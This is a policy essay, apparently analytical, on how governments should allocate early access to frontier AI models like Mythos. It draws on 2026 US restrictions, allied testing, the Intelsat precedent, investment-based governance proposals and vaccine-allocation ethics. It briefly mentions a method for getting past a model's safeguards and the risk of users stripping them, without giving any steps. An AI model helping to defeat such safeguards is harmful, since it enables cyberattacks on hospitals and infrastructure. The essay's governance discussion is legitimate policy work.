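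The official who explained the request to Politico said it had been American policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Both statements can be true if American testers went first and British testers followed before the release. It is still odd that the White House had to ask for something that was already its policy, and Mint describes the request as a change for an institute that routinely tests models early.

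The request may not have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the administration had reversed it and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters relayed the report, which the Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but the administration and both companies did not immediately reply to its requests for comment.

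### November: a call for priority, and a pact without models

In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, proposed a clearer rule. She said that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access to the best American models, and that withholding Mythos from them had been wrong. She argued that the United States depends on these partners and should build a common set of AI tools with them, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her proposal. He said that Australia naturally wants to be first in line, but that he could see why Americans would be careful about who gets access.

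The administration was working with a different group of partners through Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026 it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Its critics say it is not binding, centres on American interests and leaves out Canada and Mexico. At its June summit, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

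On 15 November the United States and nine of these partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text. The signers agree to protect both the sensitive technologies whose theft or transfer to hostile actors would harm the signers and the infrastructure that AI supply chains rely on, such as ports and power networks. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on security and resilience.

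The pact's preamble refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but no signer promises another access to a model, whether early or later. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI.

Within about a day of the signing, the Commerce Department issued new controls that require exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The department regards these countries as likely places for chips to be diverted to forbidden buyers. Legal 500 notes an exception for buyers whose parent company is American, provided they report certain details. The United Arab Emirates kept better terms under changes made in July. Officials presume that they will approve its licences, and buyers on an approved list need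 none. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) adds that the department may extend the licence requirement to more countries.

None of this settled who gets models early. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord and set dates for outside audits, board reviews and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's account of the White House statement does not mention foreign access.

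### Which allies?

These decisions form a rough order of access. American security agencies come first, followed by American companies and infrastructure operators that officials accept. Some allied bodies come third, if neither the developer nor the White House objects. Everyone else waits for a general release or uses a version with stronger safeguards, such as Fable 5. The two-step relaxation in June and the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations both fit this pattern. The early months fit it less well, because British testers could evaluate Mythos in April, when most American companies could not.

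The vaguest part of the queue is the word "ally". Washington has several lists of friends, and they differ a good deal.

| State | Tier under the Diffusion Rule | Five Eyes | G7 | Signed the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Top | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Top | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia | Top | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Top | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Top | No | Yes | No |
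| Singapore | Middle | No | No | Yes |
| India | Middle | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | No | No | Yes |

Five of the nine states that signed with the United States in San Francisco had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Canada, which routinely shares intelligence with the United States, did not sign. An "allies next" rule could therefore favour Canada over the Emirates or the reverse, depending on which list an official uses.

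Britain is the only foreign state on all four lists, yet it lost access to two models in June and, for a time, to early testing in the autumn. If Britain cannot rely on being an ally, other allies have little reason to treat their friendship with Washington as a guarantee of access.

### Secret criteria

A foreign government that wants earlier access cannot find out how to get it, because the test that decides which models are covered is classified and the framework is unpublished. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order does not define "covered frontier model". The Information reported that by September companies were confused even about who belonged to the trusted partner programme. Conner asks, among other questions, who has been allowed to see the framework.

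Some of this secrecy has a reasonable defence. If the government published its exact test of hacking skill, an adversary might learn which skills American agencies fear most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But this only justifies hiding how officials assess models. Publishing the criteria for countries, such as requirements to screen staff, log every request and report any flaws found, would not help anyone attack a network.

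The administration's other reply, that the companies decide everything, makes matters worse for an excluded ally. If Anthropic turns the ally away at an official's request, the company and the government can each say the other is responsible, leaving the ally with nobody to persuade.

### Access that ends overnight

The June ban gave allies no warning, which is defensible in an emergency. If officials really believed that users could strip the safeguards from a powerful hacking model, a month's notice would have given attackers a month to use it. The government also restored access in less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout.

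But the ban was poorly suited to the danger. According to Anthropic, the worry was a method of getting past Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could use as easily as a Japanese one. Nationality matters if the worry is foreign spies, and an official could add that the United States can arrest an American who misuses the model more easily than someone abroad. Neither point justifies treating allies and adversaries alike, which was RUSI's objection. And because the company could not sort users by nationality, Americans lost access to the models too, which was presumably unintended.

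Refusing to exempt Britain made sense only if the aim was to exclude foreigners because they were foreign. An exemption for a known agency with monitored accounts would have been consistent with an aim of stopping misuse, and the trusted partner talks at Evian suggest that some officials agreed.

### Security mixed with trade

The home state's case for giving allies early access depends heavily on trusting them to guard it, but much of what American officials said in 2026 was about commerce. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default". Ya Libnan wrote that the administration judges partners by how far they help America win the AI race. It also noted that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June, while Washington was still restricting their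 access to frontier models.

Officials can reply that trade and security overlap, and they are partly right. Alliances have always involved bargains that combine the two. A country that makes chip equipment and keeps it from hostile buyers protects the United States, and one whose hospitals depend on American AI has a stake in keeping the models safe.

A trade bargain is still poor evidence that a government can keep a model secure. If the three Japanese banks got Mythos because the US Treasury secretary had met Japan's prime minister, their access doesn't show that their security was better than that of the European regulators Anthropic had refused. Singapore, by contrast, signed a declaration on protecting technology and almost immediately appeared on a list of places from which technology might leak. Both judgments about Singapore may be correct, since a state can be a good partner in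 general and still have careless chip dealers. But a government in Singapore's position could not have predicted how it would fare in one programme from its standing in the other.

The trade aim also conflicts with the security aim. A company can't become the world's default supplier of a model if foreign customers could suddenly lose access to it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, complained in July that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. He was responding to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had nearly caught up with Fable. Some allies want to help make the rules as well as have access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

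### If every home state did the same

The arguments from legal authority and from the duty to citizens apply to any home state, including China. It is the home state of Moonshot AI, the company that made Kimi K3, and could put its own agencies first and friendly states next for the same reasons as the United States. An American objection that China would misuse its priority would rest on China's conduct, not on its status as a home state. If both governments followed this principle, most other countries would have to align with one of them to get early access. Countries with no frontier developer and no close ties to either power would have no claim, however vulnerable their hospitals were.

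A defender of putting the home state first can accept this and reply that governments exist to look after their own people, so someone else must look after everyone else. That reply is easier to accept for a 30-day head start than for an exclusion with no end date. There were American examples of both in 2026.

### Conditions without a ranking

The Diffusion Rule avoided secrecy by publishing where each country stood, but dozens of friendly governments thereby learned that they were in the second tier. An unpublished queue avoids that insult, which may be part of its appeal to diplomats.

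Washington could publish its conditions for access without publishing a ranking or disclosing the classified test of hacking ability. It could state the longest head start that American agencies will take, the security standards that a foreign tester must meet, and the notice that an approved partner will get before losing access. It could make an exception to the notice period for emergencies, which would expire unless officials renewed it. Britain could then plan around a known delay, and a country like Singapore could find out what it had to fix.

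## Access in return for contribution

A state could also claim that it has earned early access to a frontier model by supplying some of what was needed to build it. Training a model takes money, chips, electricity, data and skilled researchers, and even the United States gets some of these from abroad. Belfield lists what American allies could contribute: chip-making machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

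Offering other states a share in a project gives them a reason to join it instead of racing against it. A government that owns part of the project would also lose money by sabotaging it.

Contribution also helps when computing power is scarce, because a state that pays for extra servers adds the capacity it uses. Any security argument against giving that state a dangerous model still applies.

### Intelsat

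The closest precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build one alone but chose a joint project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says it did so because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It expected that a network run by the telephone company AT&T would neglect those countries.

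Governments began signing the founding treaty in August 1964, and Britain published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It gave each member a percentage quota. The member paid that share of the construction costs, at first estimated at $200 million, and in return owned the same share of the satellites and had the same share of the votes. When the governing committee allotted satellite capacity, it tried to meet every request but had to give "due consideration" to quotas.

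The negotiators based the quotas on estimated telephone traffic, so the members that expected to use the network most also paid most. The United States started with just over 60% of the votes. New members reduced everyone's quota, but the treaty limited their combined quota to 17%, which kept the American share above half. Even so, the United States could not decide the most important questions alone, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite. These decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, though after 60 days of deadlock some needed only 8.5.

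In exchange for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. When talks opened in 1969, Kuwait objected that fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of the shares if investment followed use (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

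Countries could use the network without investing in it. The preamble to the 1964 treaty promised all states access and the chance to invest if they wanted to. Users paid a charge per unit of capacity, and investors got back the part that covered their capital. This was easier to agree on for satellites than it would be for a model like Mythos, because giving Nigeria telephone service did not make the United States less safe, and armed forces set up separate satellite systems for secret communications.

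### Four ways to divide a model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting the whole world buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. All shares would earn profit, but some would carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the company could restrict the other classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and could use class C for founders' shares.

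Share classes can separate profit from control almost completely. Suppose a company issues 900 class A shares, 90 class B shares and 10 class C shares. A foreign government that buys 200 class A shares reaches the 20% cap and collects a fifth of the profit, but it has only 200 of the 11,800 votes, or 1.7%. A company could choose a different mix of shares that gives outsiders more say.

Forethought proposes replacing the competing companies with one project, modelled on Intelsat and owned mainly by governments. Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that supply the chip industry. Each would pay in proportion to its equity, which the plan divides as follows.

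| Who holds the equity | Share | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Investment |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Investment |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Reserved for them, half in equal shares and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Purchase, in stages |

Only countries can vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders hold 67% of the equity, just enough to approve either step without other countries' votes if they all agree.

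A country outside the project is in good standing if it agrees not to train frontier models. In return, it gets cheap but restricted use of the project's models through an API, its share of the reserved equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refuses gets none of these.

Belfield also expects the United States to run his allied partnership. It would consult its allies and then decide, and an ally that disliked the decision could complain or leave. His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, which sorted allies into three tiers that reflected how much each paid, how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. Of the four designs, this comes closest to a rule about early access, since it gives some contributors access before others.

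Once the partnership had trained a model, it could run the model centrally and give users in every member state accounts. It could instead send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state, which could adapt the model and offer access to it there. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that no licensed body copied the model or trained dangerous abilities into it. Local copies can respond faster and are harder to switch off, but they are easier to steal.

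*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to compete alone. The project is meant to keep them from depending on the United States or China at all. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or researchers, and the project could give them access in proportion to their contributions. The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether members would license the models, use them through a central operator or publish them.

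The main doubt about this plan is how good its models would be. According to figures the blueprint cites, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues hope to close part of the gap by pooling resources, building large European data centres and betting on new methods. The chips would still come mostly from American companies, so Washington could slow the project by withholding them. Members would have secure access to the project's model, but it might be much weaker than the American model they had been refused.

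### What counts as a contribution

Intelsat could use quotas partly because money is easy to measure. Once a project accepts contributions other than money, someone has to decide how to compare them, for example how many chips a year of a scientist's work is worth.

The designs give little attention to raw materials. Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the largest producers of copper, which data centres need in large amounts. Buyers pay for this copper, but they also pay TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and nobody thinks this cancels Taiwan's contribution. Buyers can get copper elsewhere, however, while nobody can replace TSMC soon. A rule that credits chips but not copper therefore rewards states more for their bargaining power than for their help.

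If states earned their shares in Forethought's plan by contributing, Taiwan would be near the top of the list. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founders because its presence might discourage China from taking part, though Taiwan could join later.

Training data raises a similar problem. Developers took much of it from public web pages, so people in nearly every country supplied some of it, usually without payment. Abecassis and colleagues see more value in pooling data that is private or expensive, such as examples labelled by experts. That makes sense for a project trying to attract data it lacks, but it is an odd way to reward people who helped, because it ignores those who were never paid. Rewarding countries for public text would do little for the poorest ones, however, since so much of the web is in English.

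Researchers are hard to assign to a single country. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count can include someone who was born in Delhi and has worked in California for twenty years. India and the United States could both claim that person as a contribution.

A promise not to compete may be worth more than any of these. Forethought's good-standing rule rewards such a promise, but France would give up a possible frontier programme in return for the same restricted API access that Chad would get for giving up almost nothing. That may not be enough for France. To prevent a race, a project has to offer the most to the states most able to start one, which can conflict with rewarding the states that have helped most.

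### Shares in the company, or use of the model

A government that owns shares in Lockheed Martin receives dividends, but it cannot buy an F-35 without Washington's approval, however many shares it owns. Bostrom accepts that the same could happen with AI. The host government keeps the power to restrict foreign sales, and he thinks it may do so. Shareholders could vote for the company to sell its model more widely, but their votes would not override an export ban.

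Sovereign funds from Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it made no exception for countries whose funds had invested.

Profit is still useful to a government, which could spend its dividends on hospitals or on defences it can buy elsewhere. But dividends arrive too late to help a ministry that needs the model this month to find flaws in its own network.

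Bostrom suggests ways to protect foreign investors from an American government that wants to seize the company. The company could place data centres abroad, where other governments could take them over as a last resort. It could also give several foreign governments a cryptographic key and build American data centres that stop working unless enough of those governments keep sending a signal. Forethought's project has similar kill switches. Kill switches would give contributors real leverage by letting them stop everyone from using a model, but wouldn't let any one government use it alone.

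Linking access directly to contribution, as in the F-35 programme, protects contributors better, though not completely. The United States removed Turkey from that programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkey had helped fund it and made parts for the aircraft. Belfield gives the older example of the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

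Contributors are safer if the project continues to depend on them. The Netherlands can threaten to stop supplying chip-making machines, whereas a state that has made a one-off payment has nothing left to withhold. Belfield adds that excluded allies could combine their chips, energy and researchers in a rival project. He doubts that this threat is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China.

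### States that cannot pay

Under a strict contribution rule, a state with nothing to contribute has no claim to access. The number of states this excludes depends on how much they must contribute. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, so 1% of one would cost $206 million, which most governments could afford if they thought it worthwhile. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and 1% of that would be $10 billion, close to Malawi's annual GDP.

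Under Forethought's proposal, only countries that hold more than 1% of the investment get a seat on the project's board. If every country were in good standing, India's part of the reserved equity would come to about 0.9%, so even the world's most populous country could not get a seat without buying more. Intelsat had a higher threshold for its committee, 1.5%, but small members could combine their quotas and send one representative. An AI project could copy that rule with almost no disadvantage to the larger members.

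Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, but asks what the realistic alternative is. A project owned by the American government alone would exclude about 96% of the world's population, while under his plan a charity, a sovereign wealth fund or a UN-controlled body could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. This is a fair argument for preferring his plan to an American monopoly. The plan is less useful to a government that wants access now, because someone would first have to fund the charity, and the shares would still not entitle anyone to use the model.

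Intelsat served poor countries better by separating use from ownership and charging everyone the same rate. Forethought reports that when competition later forced prices down in rich countries, the uniform rate brought them down in poor countries too. The arrangement lasted only while rich members were willing to support it. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to court developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

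### Is buying in fairer than inheriting a place?

Defenders of a contribution rule can argue that it would admit more states than a list like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which was based on victory in 1945. States could also improve their position by doing something useful, such as saving money, building power stations or training engineers. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has no permanent seat and did not exist as a state when the UN Charter came into force, but it could afford a large stake in an AI company.

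But much of what states can contribute is inherited too. The United Arab Emirates' wealth comes largely from its oil, and Dutch and Taiwanese companies took decades to build the skills that now make them indispensable. A country that starts today could not catch up before the next few models appear.

Existing members also limit how much power newcomers can gain. Intelsat's first treaty limited all later members to a combined 17% of the votes. Forethought's plan would let outsiders buy up to 23% of the equity, which is too little to block a decision that the nine founders agree on. In Bostrom's version, American officials could still review foreign purchases on security grounds and block them or limit the buyer's votes.

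Some screening is necessary, because a rule that admitted any state able to pay would have to admit Russia. Bostrom reserves extra votes for countries that accept common rules, and Belfield would limit his partnership to democratic allies. A state could then pay and still be excluded on political grounds, as Turkey was from the F-35 program. Before paying, it would want a contract that states what it can use, when it can use it, and what happens to its money if the home state cuts off access.

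## Priority for the states that need it most

Rules based on power, alliance or contribution leave out states that have little of any of these, even if they badly need a model. A rule based on need would give those states priority. But "need" has at least three senses here, and a state that ranks first in one may rank last in another.

### Three meanings of need

A state may need access because the new capability itself puts it in danger. Once attackers have a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and power grids are at risk if their operators cannot defend them without similar help. A state may also need access because a model could relieve poverty or disease there, for example by advising farmers or helping a nurse who works without a doctor. An allocator may instead consider where each unit of access, such as an hour of computing time, would do the most good.

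Suppose three countries, each with ten million people, ask for a month of access to a model like Mythos. Country A rushed to put its hospitals and power grid online, and the contractor that wrote the software has since closed. Country B is very poor and has few networks to attack. Country C runs its hospitals on outdated software but has engineers who could fix any flaws the model found.

| Country | People who rely on systems it cannot defend alone | People in extreme poverty | People a month of access would protect from attack |
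|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 million | 0.5 million | 0.4 million |
| B | 1 million | 6 million | 0.1 million |
| C | 4 million | 1 million | 2 million |

Country A is the most exposed, B is the poorest, and C would get the most protection from the same month of access. Allocating access by population would ignore these differences. Country B might gain far more from a model that helped nurses diagnose malaria, but an older, publicly available model might do that job nearly as well.

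Anthropic has used a measure of exposure to choose partners. When it extended Project Glasswing to more countries, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. Only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, so few national hospital systems could reach that number, while the international payments network SWIFT, one of the new partners, easily does. Of the 14 countries named as joining the programme, India is the only one that is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

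Poor countries gain something from this choice, because their banks use SWIFT too. But the measure counts the people an attack would hurt and doesn't account for whether the operator could protect them some other way. SWIFT and Samsung, another new partner, can afford excellent security teams, which a provincial water company usually can't.

### The Fair Priority Model

The best-developed need-based rule was designed for vaccines. *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020), published months before effective Covid-19 vaccines were available, proposed the Fair Priority Model, which determines how many doses each country should get and in what order. It combines three values: limiting harm, giving priority to disadvantaged people, and treating every person's life as equally important. Under the model, the most urgent harms are devastating, irreversible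 and impossible to compensate for later. Death is all three, so preventing premature deaths comes first.

In phase 1, doses go where each one would save the most years of life. The measure, standard expected years of life lost, counts how many more years a person who died would have been expected to live, using a single reference table based on the lowest death rates observed anywhere. If the table gives a 30-year-old another 60 years, a death at 30 counts as 60 lost years in both Malawi and Japan. National life expectancy tables would count the Malawian death as a smaller loss because Malawians die younger on average.

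Phase 2 keeps that measure and adds two economic ones: how much a dose would reduce the poverty gap (the amount by which poor people's incomes fall short of a fixed poverty line) and how much national income it would save. Emanuel and colleagues count total income because income per head would favour countries with small populations. Total income can favour richer countries, since reopening a German factory may save more money than reopening a Malawian one, but the poverty measure partly corrects for this.

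Phase 3 starts with the countries where the virus is spreading fastest and continues until every country has enough vaccine to stop transmission, which was expected to require immunity in 60 to 70% of the population. All countries would change phase at roughly the same time, when worldwide indicators reached a set level. For example, Phase 2 might begin once the world lost no more years of life to Covid-19 than to influenza.

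Emanuel and colleagues also accept that shared institutions and identity may justify a government in giving its own citizens some priority, but not absolute priority. Under the model, a government may keep doses until each infection in its country leads to fewer than one new infection on average. After that, it should release further doses if they could prevent substantial harm in countries that have not controlled the virus.

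The World Health Organization had proposed a simpler plan, in which each country would first get enough doses for 3% of its population, then more doses in proportion to population until every country had vaccinated 20%. Emanuel and colleagues objected that this treats countries identically when their situations differ. Two countries of the same size can have very different numbers of early deaths, and nobody would think it right to distribute HIV drugs by population instead of by the number of people with HIV.

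The objection is sound in principle, but it matters less when every country is in danger and good data are scarce. *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, a modelling study, found that allocating doses in proportion to population was both efficient and equitable for a supply of 2 billion doses in 2021. Exposure to AI-assisted hacking, however, probably varies more between countries than exposure to Covid-19 did, because it depends on how much of a country's infrastructure is online.

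Another critic, in *Combatting Covid-19*, calls the Fair Priority Model unethically selective and says it has remarkably little to offer on allocation between countries. The complaint about allocation seems mistaken, since the measures in all three phases rank countries and leave each government to choose who gets vaccinated. The charge of selectivity has more force, because counting lost years gives an old person's death less weight than a young person's.

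### From doses to access

For AI, the equivalent of phase 1 would be to prevent deaths from attacks on hospitals, power and water. The years of life that one unit of access saves by protecting a given system would be

*p* × *L* × *d* × *r* ÷ *u*

where *p* is the chance of a serious attack in the coming year, *L* the years of life it would cost, *d* the part of the risk that comes from flaws the model can find, *r* the proportion of those flaws that staff repair, and *u* the units of access used. The formula assumes that each flaw adds equally to the risk.

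Suppose a hospital network has a 10% chance of an attack that would destroy 5,000 years of life. The model can find the flaws behind half of that risk, and staff have time to repair 40% of them. Access then saves 0.10 × 5,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 100 years of life on average. If the search takes 20 units of access, each unit saves five years. With enough engineers to repair 80% of the flaws, the same access would save twice as many years.

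The economic measures from phase 2 could stay the same, but they would be very hard to predict. Dennis and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether AI will raise growth modestly or enormously. A claim that Nepal would gain more per hour of access than Bolivia would be close to a guess.

Phase 3 has no good equivalent. Malicious software spreads between networks, but no level of protection makes attacks die out the way an epidemic does when enough people are immune. The limit on favouring one's own citizens therefore needs a different basis. A home state could agree to give up its priority once it had checked a fixed list of hospitals and power companies, whether or not they were safe by then.

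The evidence would also be poorer than it was for vaccines. Hospitals counted Covid-19 deaths, but few record deaths caused by cyberattacks, and past attacks are a weak guide to future ones because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. Publishing a ranking of the countries with the worst-defended hospitals would help attackers, so an allocator might have to keep it secret. Excluded states could then check the allocator's decisions no better than they can check Washington's.

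Vaccinating people in Malawi requires sending doses there, but specialists elsewhere could use a model to find and repair flaws in the country's hospital software without giving its government the model. The government would have to let foreigners see the weaknesses in its systems, and some governments would refuse. This option still matters because a hacking model, unlike a vaccine, can harm other countries. A needy government might use it against a neighbour or let it leak, so a need-based rule must still include a security check before anyone gets direct access.

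### How much do rich states owe?

Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it, would give more weight to a benefit from access in Country B than to an equal benefit in Country A. They could still put A first if an attack there would do enough harm. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach a decent minimum. They would give A's hospitals a strong claim as long as an attack could leave patients without care, but the claim would end once the hospitals were safe enough, even if American hospitals still had a better model.

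The philosopher John Rawls proposed a duty with a similar end point in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that well-off societies must help "burdened" ones build institutions that allow them to govern themselves decently, and that the duty ends once they can. Rawls thought a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and he did not consider the remaining inequality between self-governing countries unjust in itself.

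Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge apply Rawls's theory of justice within a country to the whole world. They argue that trade and international rules shape people's lives much as domestic institutions do, so global inequalities should also benefit the worst off. Pogge adds that rich states help impose rules that harm the poor. If so, one reason for those states to share would be to repair damage they have caused.

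Rawls's duty of assistance could require the United States to help a poor country secure its hospitals and train engineers to maintain them, but not to help it keep up with each new American model. On Beitz's view, the United States could keep a head start only if that left the world's worst-off people better off than sharing would. This might be true if American testers used the time to repair software that clinics everywhere rely on. It would be hard to argue if an intelligence agency kept the software's flaws secret to use them for spying.

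### Sharing gains or sharing access

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. As a cautionary example, it cites the Chamberlen family, London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Mothers and babies elsewhere died in births that forceps might have made safe.

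One of the paper's five arguments relies on human rights. People can claim a technology when it is the only way, or the best practical way, to meet a basic need. The paper doubts that AI is the only way in many of its current uses, and it accepts that the claim ends once the need is met. The other four arguments, which do not have that limit, are based on the good that sharing could do at little relative cost, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide so much, the debt that inventors owe to shared human knowledge, and the injustice of the world economy. As evidence of how much birthplace matters, the paper reports that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country.

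These arguments support a claim to benefits rather than to a particular model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say the benefits could reach people through direct access, cheap products, public services or money. So a country denied Mythos by Washington would have no complaint under their principle if its people gained enough in some other way. They also allow some people to receive more than others, and they don't say who should be served first when there isn't enough for everyone.

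Dennis and colleagues compare three practical options for a rich state, which could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Price is one obstacle to access. In January 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would have cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do in some markets, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could also subsidise access or lend poor countries the money to pay for it. The US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million of financing for purchases of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023.

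Money is the most flexible of the three, because the recipient can spend it on something other than AI. But a poor government can't use it to buy early access if the developer won't sell. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once on digital infrastructure and specialised applications for health, farming and other development goals. These carry less risk than sharing a general frontier model, but they don't provide early access. The paper leaves open whether the poorest countries should get more or faster help, or whether shares should be equal or proportional to population.

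*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also sets out what countries need to have in place before they can benefit. A model like Mythos falls under two parts of the framework, because it could protect a poor country's hospitals but is also a capability that the framework aims to contain.

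The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) reports more specific measures that experts suggested at a workshop held by the group. These included shared public datasets, openly available models, computing credits, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines. Countries with a common problem, such as an unreliable power grid, could also form a coalition regardless of income. These measures would help countries use AI in the long run, but they would not provide early access to a new model.

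*Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), by T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, comes closer to guaranteeing access. It proposes binding access rights and clauses that would keep a service running under stress. Such a clause would have helped foreign users during the June ban, but it protects states that already have access and gives no priority to needy states still waiting for it.

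In practice, rich states may share with the countries most useful to them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats financial benefits and monitored access to frontier models as inducements that could bring other states into a coalition for safe AI or help the United States keep its lead. A poor country with no AI programme and few diplomatic options would have little claim under that reasoning. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect current approaches to sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They note that poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that India might use its large market to demand better terms for poorer countries generally. That could work if India has enough bargaining power and is willing to use it for others.

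### Can the neediest states use it?

About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and many countries lack steady electricity or trained staff. Wiaterek and Snoeij think few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Even a large country with many engineers can struggle to use them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Making of a Mythos* argues that India needs to update or replace the old systems that run its critical infrastructure. If the company that made a power station's control software no longer exists, finding another flaw in it may not help much.

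Emanuel and colleagues faced the same problem with vaccines. They agreed that sending scarce doses to a country that could not administer them would be wrong, but thought a fair scheme might also have to help poorer countries build the capacity they lacked. An AI allocator could do this by reserving an allowance for a country and paying for engineers to help use it. Without such help, a rule based on benefit per unit would keep sending access to countries that already had the staff.

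The vaccine scheme set few conditions on governments. Emanuel and colleagues opposed cutting off a country because its government was unjust, since ordinary people would suffer. They made an exception for extreme mismanagement, such as a ruling elite hoarding the doses. Conditions on AI access should be stricter because a government could use a hacking model to harm its citizens directly, for example by targeting journalists, whereas hoarding vaccine leaves them unprotected. The allocator could reasonably limit the model to named hospitals and utilities and require access to its logs.

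### Would governments exaggerate their need?

A government that wants access has a reason to exaggerate how poorly defended its hospitals are. But Emanuel and colleagues thought countries were unlikely to exaggerate their Covid-19 outbreaks, because they also had to reassure investors and visitors. This pressure is probably stronger for AI access, because a government that announces its power grid is easy to hack may attract hackers as well as lose investors. Some governments might therefore understate their need.

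This restraint weakens if governments can apply confidentially, as they would probably have to. The allocator would then need its own inspectors. They could use an older model to test a sample of an applicant's systems and compare the results with the government's claims, but they would learn where the country is weak. A government that distrusts the United States is unlikely to admit American inspectors, so it might prefer a team from several countries.

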